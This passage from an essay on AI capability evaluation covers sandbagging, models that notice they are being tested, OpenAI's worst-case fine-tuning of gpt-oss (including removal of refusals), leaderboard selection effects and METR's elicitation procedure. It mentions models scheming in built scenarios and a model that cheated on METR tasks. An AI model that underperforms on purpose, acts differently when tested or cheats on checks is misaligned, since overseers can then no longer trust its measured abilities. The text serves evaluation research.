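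How often a model mentions testing is a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of the earlier GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often. According to Kumari, Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect.

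Nearly all of this evidence is about how models tend to behave, while capability tests measure what they can do. A model that behaves better when it notices it is being tested hasn't necessarily hidden a skill. The closest evidence on hidden skill comes from 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues, cited by Taylor and colleagues, in which models schemed strategically, but in scenarios built to draw this out. OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. So the conditions for sandbagging are largely in place, but there is little evidence that released models do it on ordinary capability tests. For most low scores today, a bad scaffold or a small budget is probably a more likely explanation than deliberate failure.

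### OpenAI tests its own model at its worst

Fine-tuning is also useful when nobody suspects a model of underperforming on purpose. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, so anyone could train them further and OpenAI could not take them back. A test of the released version would have measured something an attacker could easily change. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

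They used reinforcement learning to train it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking tasks with a command line and browser. In the biology training, they also rewarded the model for complying with requests it would otherwise have refused. For the hacking tests, they kept the professional-level exercises out of the training set and blocked websites that contained solutions.

In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests after fine-tuning. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. Reading that zero as inability would have been a serious mistake, even though the model was not sandbagging. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, however, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

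In hacking, training made little difference. The score on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Neither training on successful solutions nor letting the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four points. The team estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

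OpenAI compared these results with those of its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did not beat o3 on any hacking test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after this training.

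The study makes it unlikely that a capable team could have pushed gpt-oss far beyond o3 with similar methods and data. Testing only the released version would have shown much less, particularly in biology. But the study doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training sets were small and incomplete, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try teaching the model the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also didn't fine-tune for self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracked, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and such training was unlikely to help much.

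OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss added little to the risk from other open models holds up better in one respect, because the comparison probably understates what those other models could do. OpenAI gave gpt-oss special training but tested the others without it, so gpt-oss probably looked more exceptional than it was. But the weights are still public, and people can now repeat the experiment with better scaffolds and with demonstrations from stronger models than OpenAI had in 2025.

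## The case for letting a result stand

Almost every capability test, including OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, could be repeated with better tools. There are four main arguments for letting a result stand anyway: a ranking needs one protocol for every model, reporting the best of many tries inflates scores, a claim that a model can't do something is untestable if every failure can be explained away, and decisions have deadlines. Each is a good reason to treat something as final, but usually not the claim about what a model can do.

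### Ranking models under one protocol

A ranking of models should reflect differences between the models, so evaluators have to test every model under the same protocol. If they improve the protocol for one model because it did badly, its score is no longer comparable with the other models' scores.

ARC Prize makes this case best. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its puzzle-game benchmark, explains why every model on the official leaderboard would get the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize wants to test how a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, just as the people who came to its testing centre hadn't seen the games before. If a model used a scaffold written for these games, its score would partly reflect the intelligence of the scaffold's designers. ARC Prize released one such scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

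ARC Prize also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both times. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. That seems too strong, because neither game was among the three the researchers worked from, and the scaffold still helped on TR87. But if scaffolds help this unevenly, a ranking could easily depend on whose scaffold happened to suit which games.

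Unequal budgets also make scores hard to compare. In December 2024, OpenAI scored 88% on an earlier ARC benchmark. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) points out that this run had a practically unlimited budget, while earlier competitors had far less and had already shown that a bigger search budget improved results. Nobody can tell from those scores alone how much of OpenAI's lead came from its model.

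However, a fixed protocol settles how models rank but leaves open the limit of each model's ability. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on TR87 under the official rules, and that is the right number for the leaderboard. But ARC Prize itself inferred from the 97.1% that models can solve such games with the right handcrafted strategy. McFadyen and colleagues point out more generally that a shared set-up doesn't guarantee full elicitation. They recommend comparing generations of models across the same wide range of token budgets, since one model may lead at a million tokens and another at 50 million.

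People also disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing models. OpenAI recommends using tests with the settings from its own products. A fair comparison of this kind would have to let every developer's model use the features built for it, so it would also rank those features. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, separately labelled, as it did with Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%. It also let Astra write and run its own code in a third scaffold, but warned that the conditions differed from those of its human testers, who had no code interpreter.

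So the comparability argument holds for the estimate under a stated configuration. A like-for-like ranking can stand for as long as people want to know how models compare under that configuration.

### The best of ten tries

Elicitation means trying things and keeping what works, and that can inflate a score even when nothing works. Suppose a model's true accuracy on some kind of question is 50%. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error is

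√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. An evaluator tries ten prompts, none of which makes any real difference, and reports the highest score. If the ten scores are independent, the best of them averages about 1.54 standard errors above the truth:

50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%

The model hasn't improved and nobody has made up any data. The best of a hundred tries would average about 62.5%, and the best of ten tries at a test of only 12 questions would average about 72%. A developer who wants a model to look safely below some threshold could also report the worst of ten tries at the 100 questions, which would average 42.3%.

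More elicitation can push a score above the model's true best. An evaluator has only a noisy estimate of the success rate under each protocol, and the highest of many noisy estimates is, on average, too high.

Real tries are rarely independent, because they usually use the same questions, and a question that is easy for the model under one prompt tends to be easy under another. If every pair of scores has the same correlation, ρ, the formula becomes

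expected best ≈ 50 + 1.54 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

If the model has a 90% chance of getting each easier question right and a 10% chance with each harder one, and questions are equally likely to be easy or hard, then ρ is 0.64 and the best of ten tries averages about 54.6%. If the model always gets the same questions right, ρ is 1 and all ten scores are identical, so picking the highest doesn't raise the result. That score could still be 5 points off because the 100 questions might be unusually easy or hard, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

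On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck was involved, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

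LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. It points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. But picking the highest-rated copy takes advantage of differences that small. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would average roughly 20 points above the true rating. LMArena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. It also reasonably objects that Singh and colleagues chose the amount of random variation in their simulation, which determines how large the simulated effect is.

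Both sides have an interest here, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. LMArena also says, correctly, that helping developers find their best version is good. Meta's 27 versions weren't identical, so some of the winner's lead may have been real. But Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the site's first reply skipped the main problem, which is that developers could drop the other versions without publishing their scores. A reader who sees one rating can't tell whether it was the only one or the best of 27.

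### Using the same test again and again

Selection gets worse if people also learn from the scores. In adaptive overfitting, each new attempt uses what earlier scores revealed about the test, so the method gradually fits those particular questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where competitors can submit repeatedly and see their score on the same hidden data each time.

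Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject at all. Imagine a test made up of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit many sheets of random answers and look at the scores.
2. Throw away every sheet that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, submit whichever answer is more common on the remaining sheets.

Each remaining sheet is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the majority vote adds up those advantages. With k random sheets and n questions, the final score's lead over 50% grows like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 answers, of which only 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score climbed steadily, but the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

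The Ladder algorithm reduces overfitting to a leaderboard by publishing a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, so the competitor learns nothing from small fluctuations. The leaderboard's worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, instead of with the square root of that number. An evaluator trying out prompts could do much the same by keeping a change only when it clearly helps.

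In practice, though, people seem to overfit less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on the competition site Kaggle and found little overfitting. Scores on the public part of the test were, if anything, slightly worse than on the hidden part, probably by chance. They suggest that competitors who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with final rankings based on data used only once, and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that statisticians historically wanted test sets locked away, but researchers did the opposite and benchmarks in some sense worked anyway.

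This evidence may not apply fully to tests of language models. The Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied had 3,600 public examples, while many of the agent tests have about a hundred tasks and the FrontierMath test had 12. People may also have overfitted at least one benchmark, an earlier version of ARC-AGI, over four years of competitions that involved about 10,000 evaluations, according to its creators.

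ARC Prize now tells developers that its tests are not a development tool. It also compares scores on its public and Semi-Private tasks and says that a narrowing gap could mean the Semi-Private tasks have leaked. That makes sense if the public tasks are easier, as the original ARC-AGI-3 paper claimed. But the current policy says the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. If models already do better on the Semi-Private games, a leak would widen the gap.

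The evaluator can still revise the first score by tuning on a development set and then measuring once on a held-out test set. In the example, the evaluator would pick the best of the ten prompts on the first 100 questions and then run it on 100 new ones. If all ten prompts are equally good, the new score averages 50%, without the 7.7 points gained by luck. If the winning prompt really does raise accuracy to 60%, the new score averages 60%. LMArena adopted a version of this when it promised that, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

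An evaluator who looks at the held-out score, changes the prompt and measures again has turned the held-out set into another development set. The original score may have the same problem, since someone may have tried nine other prompts before publishing it. The selection argument therefore supports a score from a protocol that the evaluator fixed before the final measurement, whether that measurement came first or fifth.

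### Making a claim of inability testable

Nobody can try every protocol, so a critic can always say that an untried one might have succeeded. If that were always enough to dismiss a failure, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability.

In the earlier formula, people who always accept the excuse are setting m, the chance that a test misses an ability, to 1 for every possible test. They can't consistently ask for more testing to rule the ability out, because on that assumption they would learn nothing if the model failed another test.

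McFadyen and colleagues point out that when a model gains little from extra computation, the cause may be a real limit or the protocol. They list ways a protocol can limit a model, such as timeouts, caps on the number of turns, poor handling of a long record, and too few chances to revise an answer. An evaluator can remove each of these and see whether the score changes, which isn't possible with a general complaint about weak elicitation.

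A developer with a low score has a reason to blame the test, so OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 wasn't convincing on its own. It became convincing when OpenAI checked what it implied, that GPT-5.6 Sol would score higher with a better memory, and the score rose. If the score hadn't moved, the excuse would have failed. The same kind of excuse did fail for Opus 4.6 on BP35, where the scaffold that had helped the model on TR87 made no difference. Another scaffold might still work on BP35, but anyone who proposes one now has to say what it would do differently.

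An evaluator can best answer the falsifiability argument by stating in advance how much effort they will make and what result would count as inability. For example, they could commit to giving a model 100 independent attempts at a task, each with a named scaffold and 50 million tokens, and to concluding that its success rate under those conditions is probably below 5% if every attempt fails. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail all 100 attempts only about 0.6% of the time, so the test had a good chance of proving the claim wrong. If someone then fine-tunes the model and it succeeds, the claim about the original conditions still stands, but any broader claim that training couldn't bring out the ability is false.

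People who want to reopen a result should name what the test lacked and say roughly how much they expect the score to rise when somebody supplies it. If the score doesn't rise, they should become more confident that the model can't do the task.

This argument concerns what a model can do, so it is a stronger reason than comparability to treat a result as final. A finding of inability that follows a serious and clearly described effort can stand until someone has a specific reason to doubt it. The argument doesn't apply to a failure after one plain prompt, because there are already many specific reasons to doubt that result.

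### Money and dates

Finally, tests are expensive. ARC Prize's policy limits a run on its Semi-Private tasks to $10,000 and uses a single run. All 12 of its published runs of Astra went over that limit, and together they cost about $360,000. Running each one five times to measure the noise would have cost about $1.8 million.

Testing also takes time. The Decoder, reporting on Epoch AI's analysis, says evaluators need laborious and costly experiments just to reproduce known results, which is one of the main reasons independent tests of openly available models take so long. Hosting companies also tend to serve new models less reliably than established ones, so testing is hardest right after a release, when people most want the results. ARC Prize promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's public release, and it couldn't keep that promise if it waited for the best scaffold.

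An evaluator can sometimes work out how much stopping a test early could have lowered a model's score. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. The score for a level is roughly the square of the model's efficiency compared with people, so a model that needed more than five times as many actions could have earned at most (1/5)², or 4%, on that level. ARC Prize considers this loss negligible. The loss could be larger if stopping the model also keeps it from reaching later levels, which carry more weight and where it might have done well.

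More testing is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. In the earlier example, a model that failed after a strong effort still had about a 4% chance of having the ability. Suppose another round of testing costs $100,000 and would detect the ability in nine out of ten such cases, and that the developer would then prevent the harm. On average, the extra round is worth its cost if the harm would exceed about $2.8 million. After only a light effort, the chance is 18% and the break-even point falls to about $620,000.

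A firm choosing a customer-service assistant could reasonably stop testing in either case. If the ability might help someone kill thousands of people, $100,000 is trivial, and a developer would need a better reason to stop, such as harm from delay or having no test likely to find something new.

The argument from cost justifies closing a decision. A developer with a Friday deadline can decide using the evidence it has, but the deadline doesn't change what the model can do. If there was a 4% chance before the deadline that the tests had missed something, the chance is still 4% afterward. The developer should record that estimate and the effort behind it, so that people know what to re-examine when a better method appears.

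The remaining doubt matters less if the developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it if a later test reveals a dangerous ability, though someone may already have used that ability. OpenAI couldn't restrict gpt-oss after releasing its weights, so it needed much stronger evidence beforehand.

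## Whether elicitation reveals an ability or supplies it

A model that failed one test may pass a later one, and whether the pass corrects the earlier result depends on where the ability came from. If a new prompt brought out something the model could already do, the first test missed it. If the prompt contained the solution, the first result was correct, and the second test measured the model and the prompt together. AISI describes elicitation as work designed to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities, a description that covers much of both cases. People who agree about every score can still disagree about which case occurred, because they differ on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

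### Knowing something and showing it

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. An English speaker who gets lost in a convoluted sentence still knows English grammar and has only run out of working memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines should make the same distinction. A machine may fail because it lacks knowledge or because a performance constraint prevents it from showing knowledge it has.

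Firestone describes two cases in which researchers removed a suspected constraint, with opposite results. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, so they seem to have known about falling all along. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

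Language models have produced both outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI stopped the scaffold from discarding the model's reasoning, which looks like the babies' case. Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on the game BP35 with or without a special scaffold, which looks more like Nim's case.

The distinction is useful only if people can agree on what counts as a constraint. Working memory, for example, is a constraint in a test of grammar but a large part of the skill in a test of mental arithmetic. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's auxiliary demands can mask what a model can do. But an evaluator has to know what the test is meant to measure before calling any demand auxiliary.

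### What happens when the model tries

Another account starts from the old philosophical idea that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. Philosophers have adapted this conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some conditions (such as a particular prompt and way of sampling its answers), it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

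"Trying" is shorthand for a pattern that an evaluator can check, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions. The output should change when a detail that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, if a model's program for a contest problem is a real attempt, replacing the public examples with others should leave its method alone, while changing the problem's rule should alter it. If the model merely copied the listed outputs into its program, the program would change with the examples and not with the rule.

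On this account, a copied or memorised answer doesn't count in the model's favour, and a refusal doesn't count against it. The point about refusals seems right for gpt-oss, which scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them.

But excluding every run that wasn't an attempt can leave very little evidence, as METR found when it dropped the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

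A harder problem also arises if safety training works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt a certain task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the conditional analysis it would have an ability that nobody could use. Defenders of the analysis can add that the model must have a real chance of making the attempt. But then, to rule out the ability, the evaluator has to show that no prompt will produce the attempt, which brings back the search that has no natural end.

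### Only whole configurations

Someone unhappy with both accounts can argue that only a whole configuration can do anything. Yang and colleagues say that their success rates describe a stated configuration, and this view takes that idea further than they do. One reason to hold it is that nobody has ever seen a set of weights solve a problem without some software to feed it text and pick its next token.

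If ability belongs to the model and scaffold together, the dispute disappears. When a model fails in one scaffold and passes in another, the results describe two different systems, and neither corrects the other. But this view makes it hard to explain why a result should be evidence about performance on a slightly different prompt. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that changing only the model can change the score enormously. The weights evidently contribute something, and most people mean that contribution when they talk about the model's ability.

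Some recent definitions fall in between. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions, so one failed item doesn't establish that a capability is missing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires an ability to survive small changes in wording. It also separates latent abilities, which prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. This distinction is easy to apply, but it probably draws the line in the wrong place. A single training example has unlocked abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden, so training sometimes reveals an ability the model already has. A long prompt can include a whole textbook, so prompting could also supply an ability the model lacked.

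### Six kinds of help

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to specific cases. The table omits the configuration view because its verdict in every case is that a different system did better.

| Help | Competence and performance | Conditional analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded prompt | Reveals, if it only makes the task clearer | Reveals, unless the model copies the answer from the prompt |
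| A calculator | Reveals, if arithmetic isn't the skill in question | Shows an ability to solve the problem with a calculator |
| A hint from an expert | Supplies whatever knowledge the hint contains | Shows an ability to finish the task from the hint onwards |
| A tool that solves the task alone | Reveals nothing about the task | Shows an ability to call the tool |
| Fine-tuning on ten examples | Probably reveals | Produces a new model, but gives indirect evidence about the old one |
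| Fine-tuning on a million examples | May well supply | Produces a new model, and says little about the old one |

Whether a calculator reveals an ability or supplies it depends on what the evaluator claims the model can do. If the claim is that the model can work out how much paint a house needs, arithmetic is incidental and the calculator removes a constraint. But if the claim is that the model can multiply eight-digit numbers, the calculator has done the task. An evaluator who hasn't said which ability the test is about can't use either account to settle the question.

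A hint can supply a step that the model would otherwise have to work out itself. In a programming contest, for example, "Treat this as a shortest-path problem" may remove most of the difficulty. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to measure this effect. It identifies the earlier steps a task depends on, then tests the model with no help, with the correct results of those steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model scores 30% unaided, 80% with the right intermediate result and 10% with a wrong one. It can do the last step fairly well when given the right result, and it evidently relies on what it is given, since a wrong result lowers its score. The 80% is therefore a sound result for the last step, but the model's score on the whole task is still 30%.

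An evaluator can detect a tool that solves the task alone by replacing the model with something trivial and checking whether the score drops. For example, ARC Prize's scaffold that replays human moves would pass the public games with almost any model.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case because no particular number of examples separates revealing an ability from supplying it. What the examples could have taught matters more than how many there are. Ten solved contest problems can hardly teach a model to program, so a model that programs well after training on them probably had most of the skill already. But ten examples are enough to teach a narrow trick, such as beating a noughts-and-crosses opponent who always makes the same moves. A million solved problems could have taught programming to a model that started with very little skill.

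Reliability also complicates the distinction between revealing an ability and supplying it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves at or above a chosen rate, which keeps lucky guesses out of the second group. A model that solves a task once in 50 tries may fall between the two. If training raises that rate to 80%, it has made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. The earlier finding that the model couldn't do the task was wrong if it meant that the model could never succeed, but not if it meant that the model didn't usually succeed.

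### Guessing until something works

People easily overlook how much feedback can reveal, because it may contain no words about the task. Suppose a program picks one of a question's four options at random, is told whether it was right, and may try ten times. The chance that every guess is wrong is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, so the program succeeds about 94% of the time without any knowledge of the subject. If it never repeats an option, it needs at most four guesses.

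McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, leaving only those that required an exact answer, because a model that could keep submitting answers might have passed by guessing. Guessing could have worked even in the runs without feedback, since any correct submission counted and a model could have submitted all four options in turn.

Requiring repeated success would not have fixed this. In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues require a model to solve a task in at least two runs, which guards against one lucky success. But a guesser with a 94% chance of success in each run will succeed at least twice in five runs almost every time. Even with one guess per run, it would do so on 37% of four-option questions.

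Exact-answer questions are harder to judge. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. Blind guessing can't explain much of that gain, since many of the answers could take any of thousands of values, so the models must have narrowed the possibilities first. But a model that can't tell which of a dozen plausible answers is right doesn't know the answer, though it can find it if something else can identify the right one.

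McFadyen and colleagues think such feedback is most realistic when it can come from something other than an answer key, such as running a program or checking a formal proof with software, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded, so its realism matters less there.

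The same issue comes up when a model writes several answers and something has to choose between them. Yang and colleagues split the result into two parts:

success rate = P(some candidate is right) × P(the submission is right, given that some candidate is)

If a model writes a correct answer for 80% of tasks but submits it in only three-quarters of those cases, it succeeds on 60%. An evaluator who reports 80% has supplied a perfect judge that picks the correct answer whenever the model has written one. Yang and colleagues call the share of tasks with a correct answer a ceiling on the success rate possible with the recorded answers, because it depends on hidden grades that no user would have.

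Their programming results show which ways of choosing among a model's programs are fair. Five cheaper models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems and then picked one themselves, which gave 376 correct submissions out of 500. When a model returned no usable choice, keeping the first available program would have added 61 correct submissions. That rule uses no information about which program is right, so it can't have supplied any programming ability. Submitting whichever program passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions. This is also fair because every contestant receives those examples as part of the problem, but choosing with the hidden tests would be unfair.

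### When a later success counts

Both tests should use the same checkpoint if a later success is to correct an earlier failure. Fine-tuning always changes the checkpoint, and the more extensive the training, the less a success shows about the original weights.

The evaluator should also finalize the prompt, the tools and any training examples before running the model on held-out tasks, so that nobody can tailor this help to the answers. The help might still contain a general method, and a tool might look up an answer, so the evaluator has to read everything that reached the model during the run, including files, search results and feedback.

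A control that gives the same help to a weaker model known to lack the ability is more informative. Suppose a new scaffold raises the stronger model's score from 20% to 70%. If it also raises the weaker model's score from 5% to 60%, the scaffold is supplying most of the ability. If the weaker model only reaches 8%, the stronger model must be contributing something the scaffold lacks.

A model that succeeds with a hint where a weaker model fails may still not be contributing the ability being tested. The shortest-path hint is useless to a model that can't program, so a weak model could fail even if the hint supplied that ability. The best control would be a model of similar general skill that lacks only the ability being tested, if one is available. For the four-option question with ten tries, random guessing is a sufficient control. It succeeds 94% of the time, so a model's score of 96% is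 almost no evidence of ability.

Finally, evaluators can measure how much help there was. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted it in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and picking one of N such options takes log₂ N bits. Some examples:

| Help | Information supplied |
|---|---|
| The right answer to one four-option question | 2 bits |
| An expert's choice among 8 proposed actions, at each of 5 steps | up to 15 bits |
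| A random four-letter password | about 19 bits |
| Picking out the only success among a million attempts | about 20 bits |
| The right answers to 100 four-option questions | 200 bits |

Feedback on guesses provides the same 2 bits gradually. If the first three guesses are wrong, the successive "no" answers provide about 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit, and the fourth option must be right.

These totals need to be compared with how much information the task requires. Two bits are enough to specify the answer to a four-option question. A 19-bit password can't contain the answers to 100 such questions, let alone the ability to program, so if it makes a model good at either, the model already had the ability. The less information the help contains relative to the answers it leads to, the more the model must have contributed.

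The measure has a serious weakness because it counts how much information someone supplied, but not how hard that information was to get. If a contest problem needs one of 32 standard methods, naming the right one takes only 5 bits, though a beginner might never find it. In a laboratory, a single bit, such as whether a reaction worked, could take months to get, while a manual with millions of bits may be free to download. An evaluator should therefore report who or what supplied the help as well as its size.

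### Help that users could supply

Unlike a claim about the model itself, a risk assessment is about what people could do with the model, whether or not the ability is the model's own. If anyone can add a calculator or a search engine, an evaluator who tests the model without them will underestimate the danger.

AISI uses elicitation to represent malicious actors who differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and how much computing they can afford. An expert in the subject can write better prompts and can also tell which answers are wrong. A hint that only a trained virologist could give therefore belongs in an assessment of what trained virologists might do with the model, but not in an assessment of what a novice might do, unless the novice could find the hint somewhere.

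By this standard, even training on the million examples can count, if the well-funded attackers OpenAI had in mind when it tested gpt-oss could collect that many and train on them. The harm to their victims would be the same whether the training revealed the ability or created it.

But counting supplied help makes it necessary to ask what the same people could do without this model. If experts working with the model succeed at a dangerous task 60% of the time, and experts with a search engine and an older model succeed 55% of the time, the new model adds 5 points. Reporting the 60% alone would blame the model for what the experts know. (It could still be the right figure for somebody planning defences, who has to deal with the whole threat.)

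If an expert supplied the hardest steps of an attack plan, a developer who writes that the model "can plan the attack" has overstated what the model can do by itself. Anyone who compares it with a model that got no such help will rank the two wrongly. The developer should say that the model failed alone and succeeded when given those steps. Then, if the steps are later published, the developer will know to reconsider its safeguards, even though the original finding is still correct.

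## How evaluators decide that they have tried hard enough

Evaluators need a rule for when to stop trying new prompts, tools and training methods. They might stop once they have worked through a checklist, or once extra effort no longer improves the model's performance. Some also argue that nobody they worry about could get better performance from the model than they did.

### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after moderate further effort by the evaluator, without requiring all that work first. Evaluators look at why the model fails. They shouldn't count a failure against the model if it has an easy fix, but they should if it remains after a genuine attempt to fix it.

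The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it at least room to reason, a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for its memory. The model should be no worse at these basics than older models. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator uses the best one.

The evaluator then runs the model on a development set, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds:

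- A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. It tends to recur, and an attentive person who knows nothing about the subject could spot it. Refusals, formatting errors and bugs in the test all count.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept.
- A trade-off has an easy fix on this task, but the fix might do harm on others.

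The evaluator fixes the spurious failures and tries to fix the rest by training the model or improving the scaffold. The evaluator can stop after addressing every major type of failure, or just the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.

Then the evaluator runs the model on the held-out test set. The evaluator may still correct spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success, but real failures remain in the results.

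Finally, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of full marks and write a report explaining what went wrong. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. They don't have to rule out lucky discoveries, since METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that helps a great deal. An outsider can check the explanations by reading the transcripts. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, which is the best test of whether the declaration was true.

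Correcting failures on the test set raises the score, and METR is much stricter about corrections that lower it. For example, to show that a model memorised a task, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution. A surprisingly high score isn't enough. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. This bias makes sense when missing a danger is the worse mistake, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two products.

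### Sorting three failures

Here is how the procedure would handle three failures on programming problems:

| Failure | Kind | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program crashes because the container lacks numpy | Spurious | Install numpy, or tell the model what is installed | Rerun it, or count it as a success |
| The model plans a delivery route by always driving to the nearest stop, which doesn't give the shortest route | Real | Try training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
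| The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Trade-off | Look for a balance that works across tasks | Leave it, unless the evaluator had already decided to patch this kind |

What happened to Opus 5.5 on the AtCoder problems counts as spurious failure under METR's guidelines, whether the container or the model caused it, because the guidelines list both a missing resource and an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. Under these guidelines, the score would have been 0.990 instead of the official 0.930.

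Other failures are harder to sort. An evaluator could blame poor scaffolding for GPT-5.6 Sol's lost reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, which would make the failure spurious. But METR lists information lost by omitting old parts of the record as a trade-off, and difficulty fitting the lessons of a long task into the model's memory as a real failure. An evaluator who labeled the lost reasoning a real failure, made an honest attempt to fix it and gave up would have let the low score stand, although OpenAI later found an easy solution.

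METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. As an optional check, it suggested running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock affects the final score.

### What METR does now

METR still uses parts of the procedure in its recent work. When it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex in February, METR (2026) read the transcripts from tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse. Some of the failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of a space or a line break, so METR rescored them. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR tried 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

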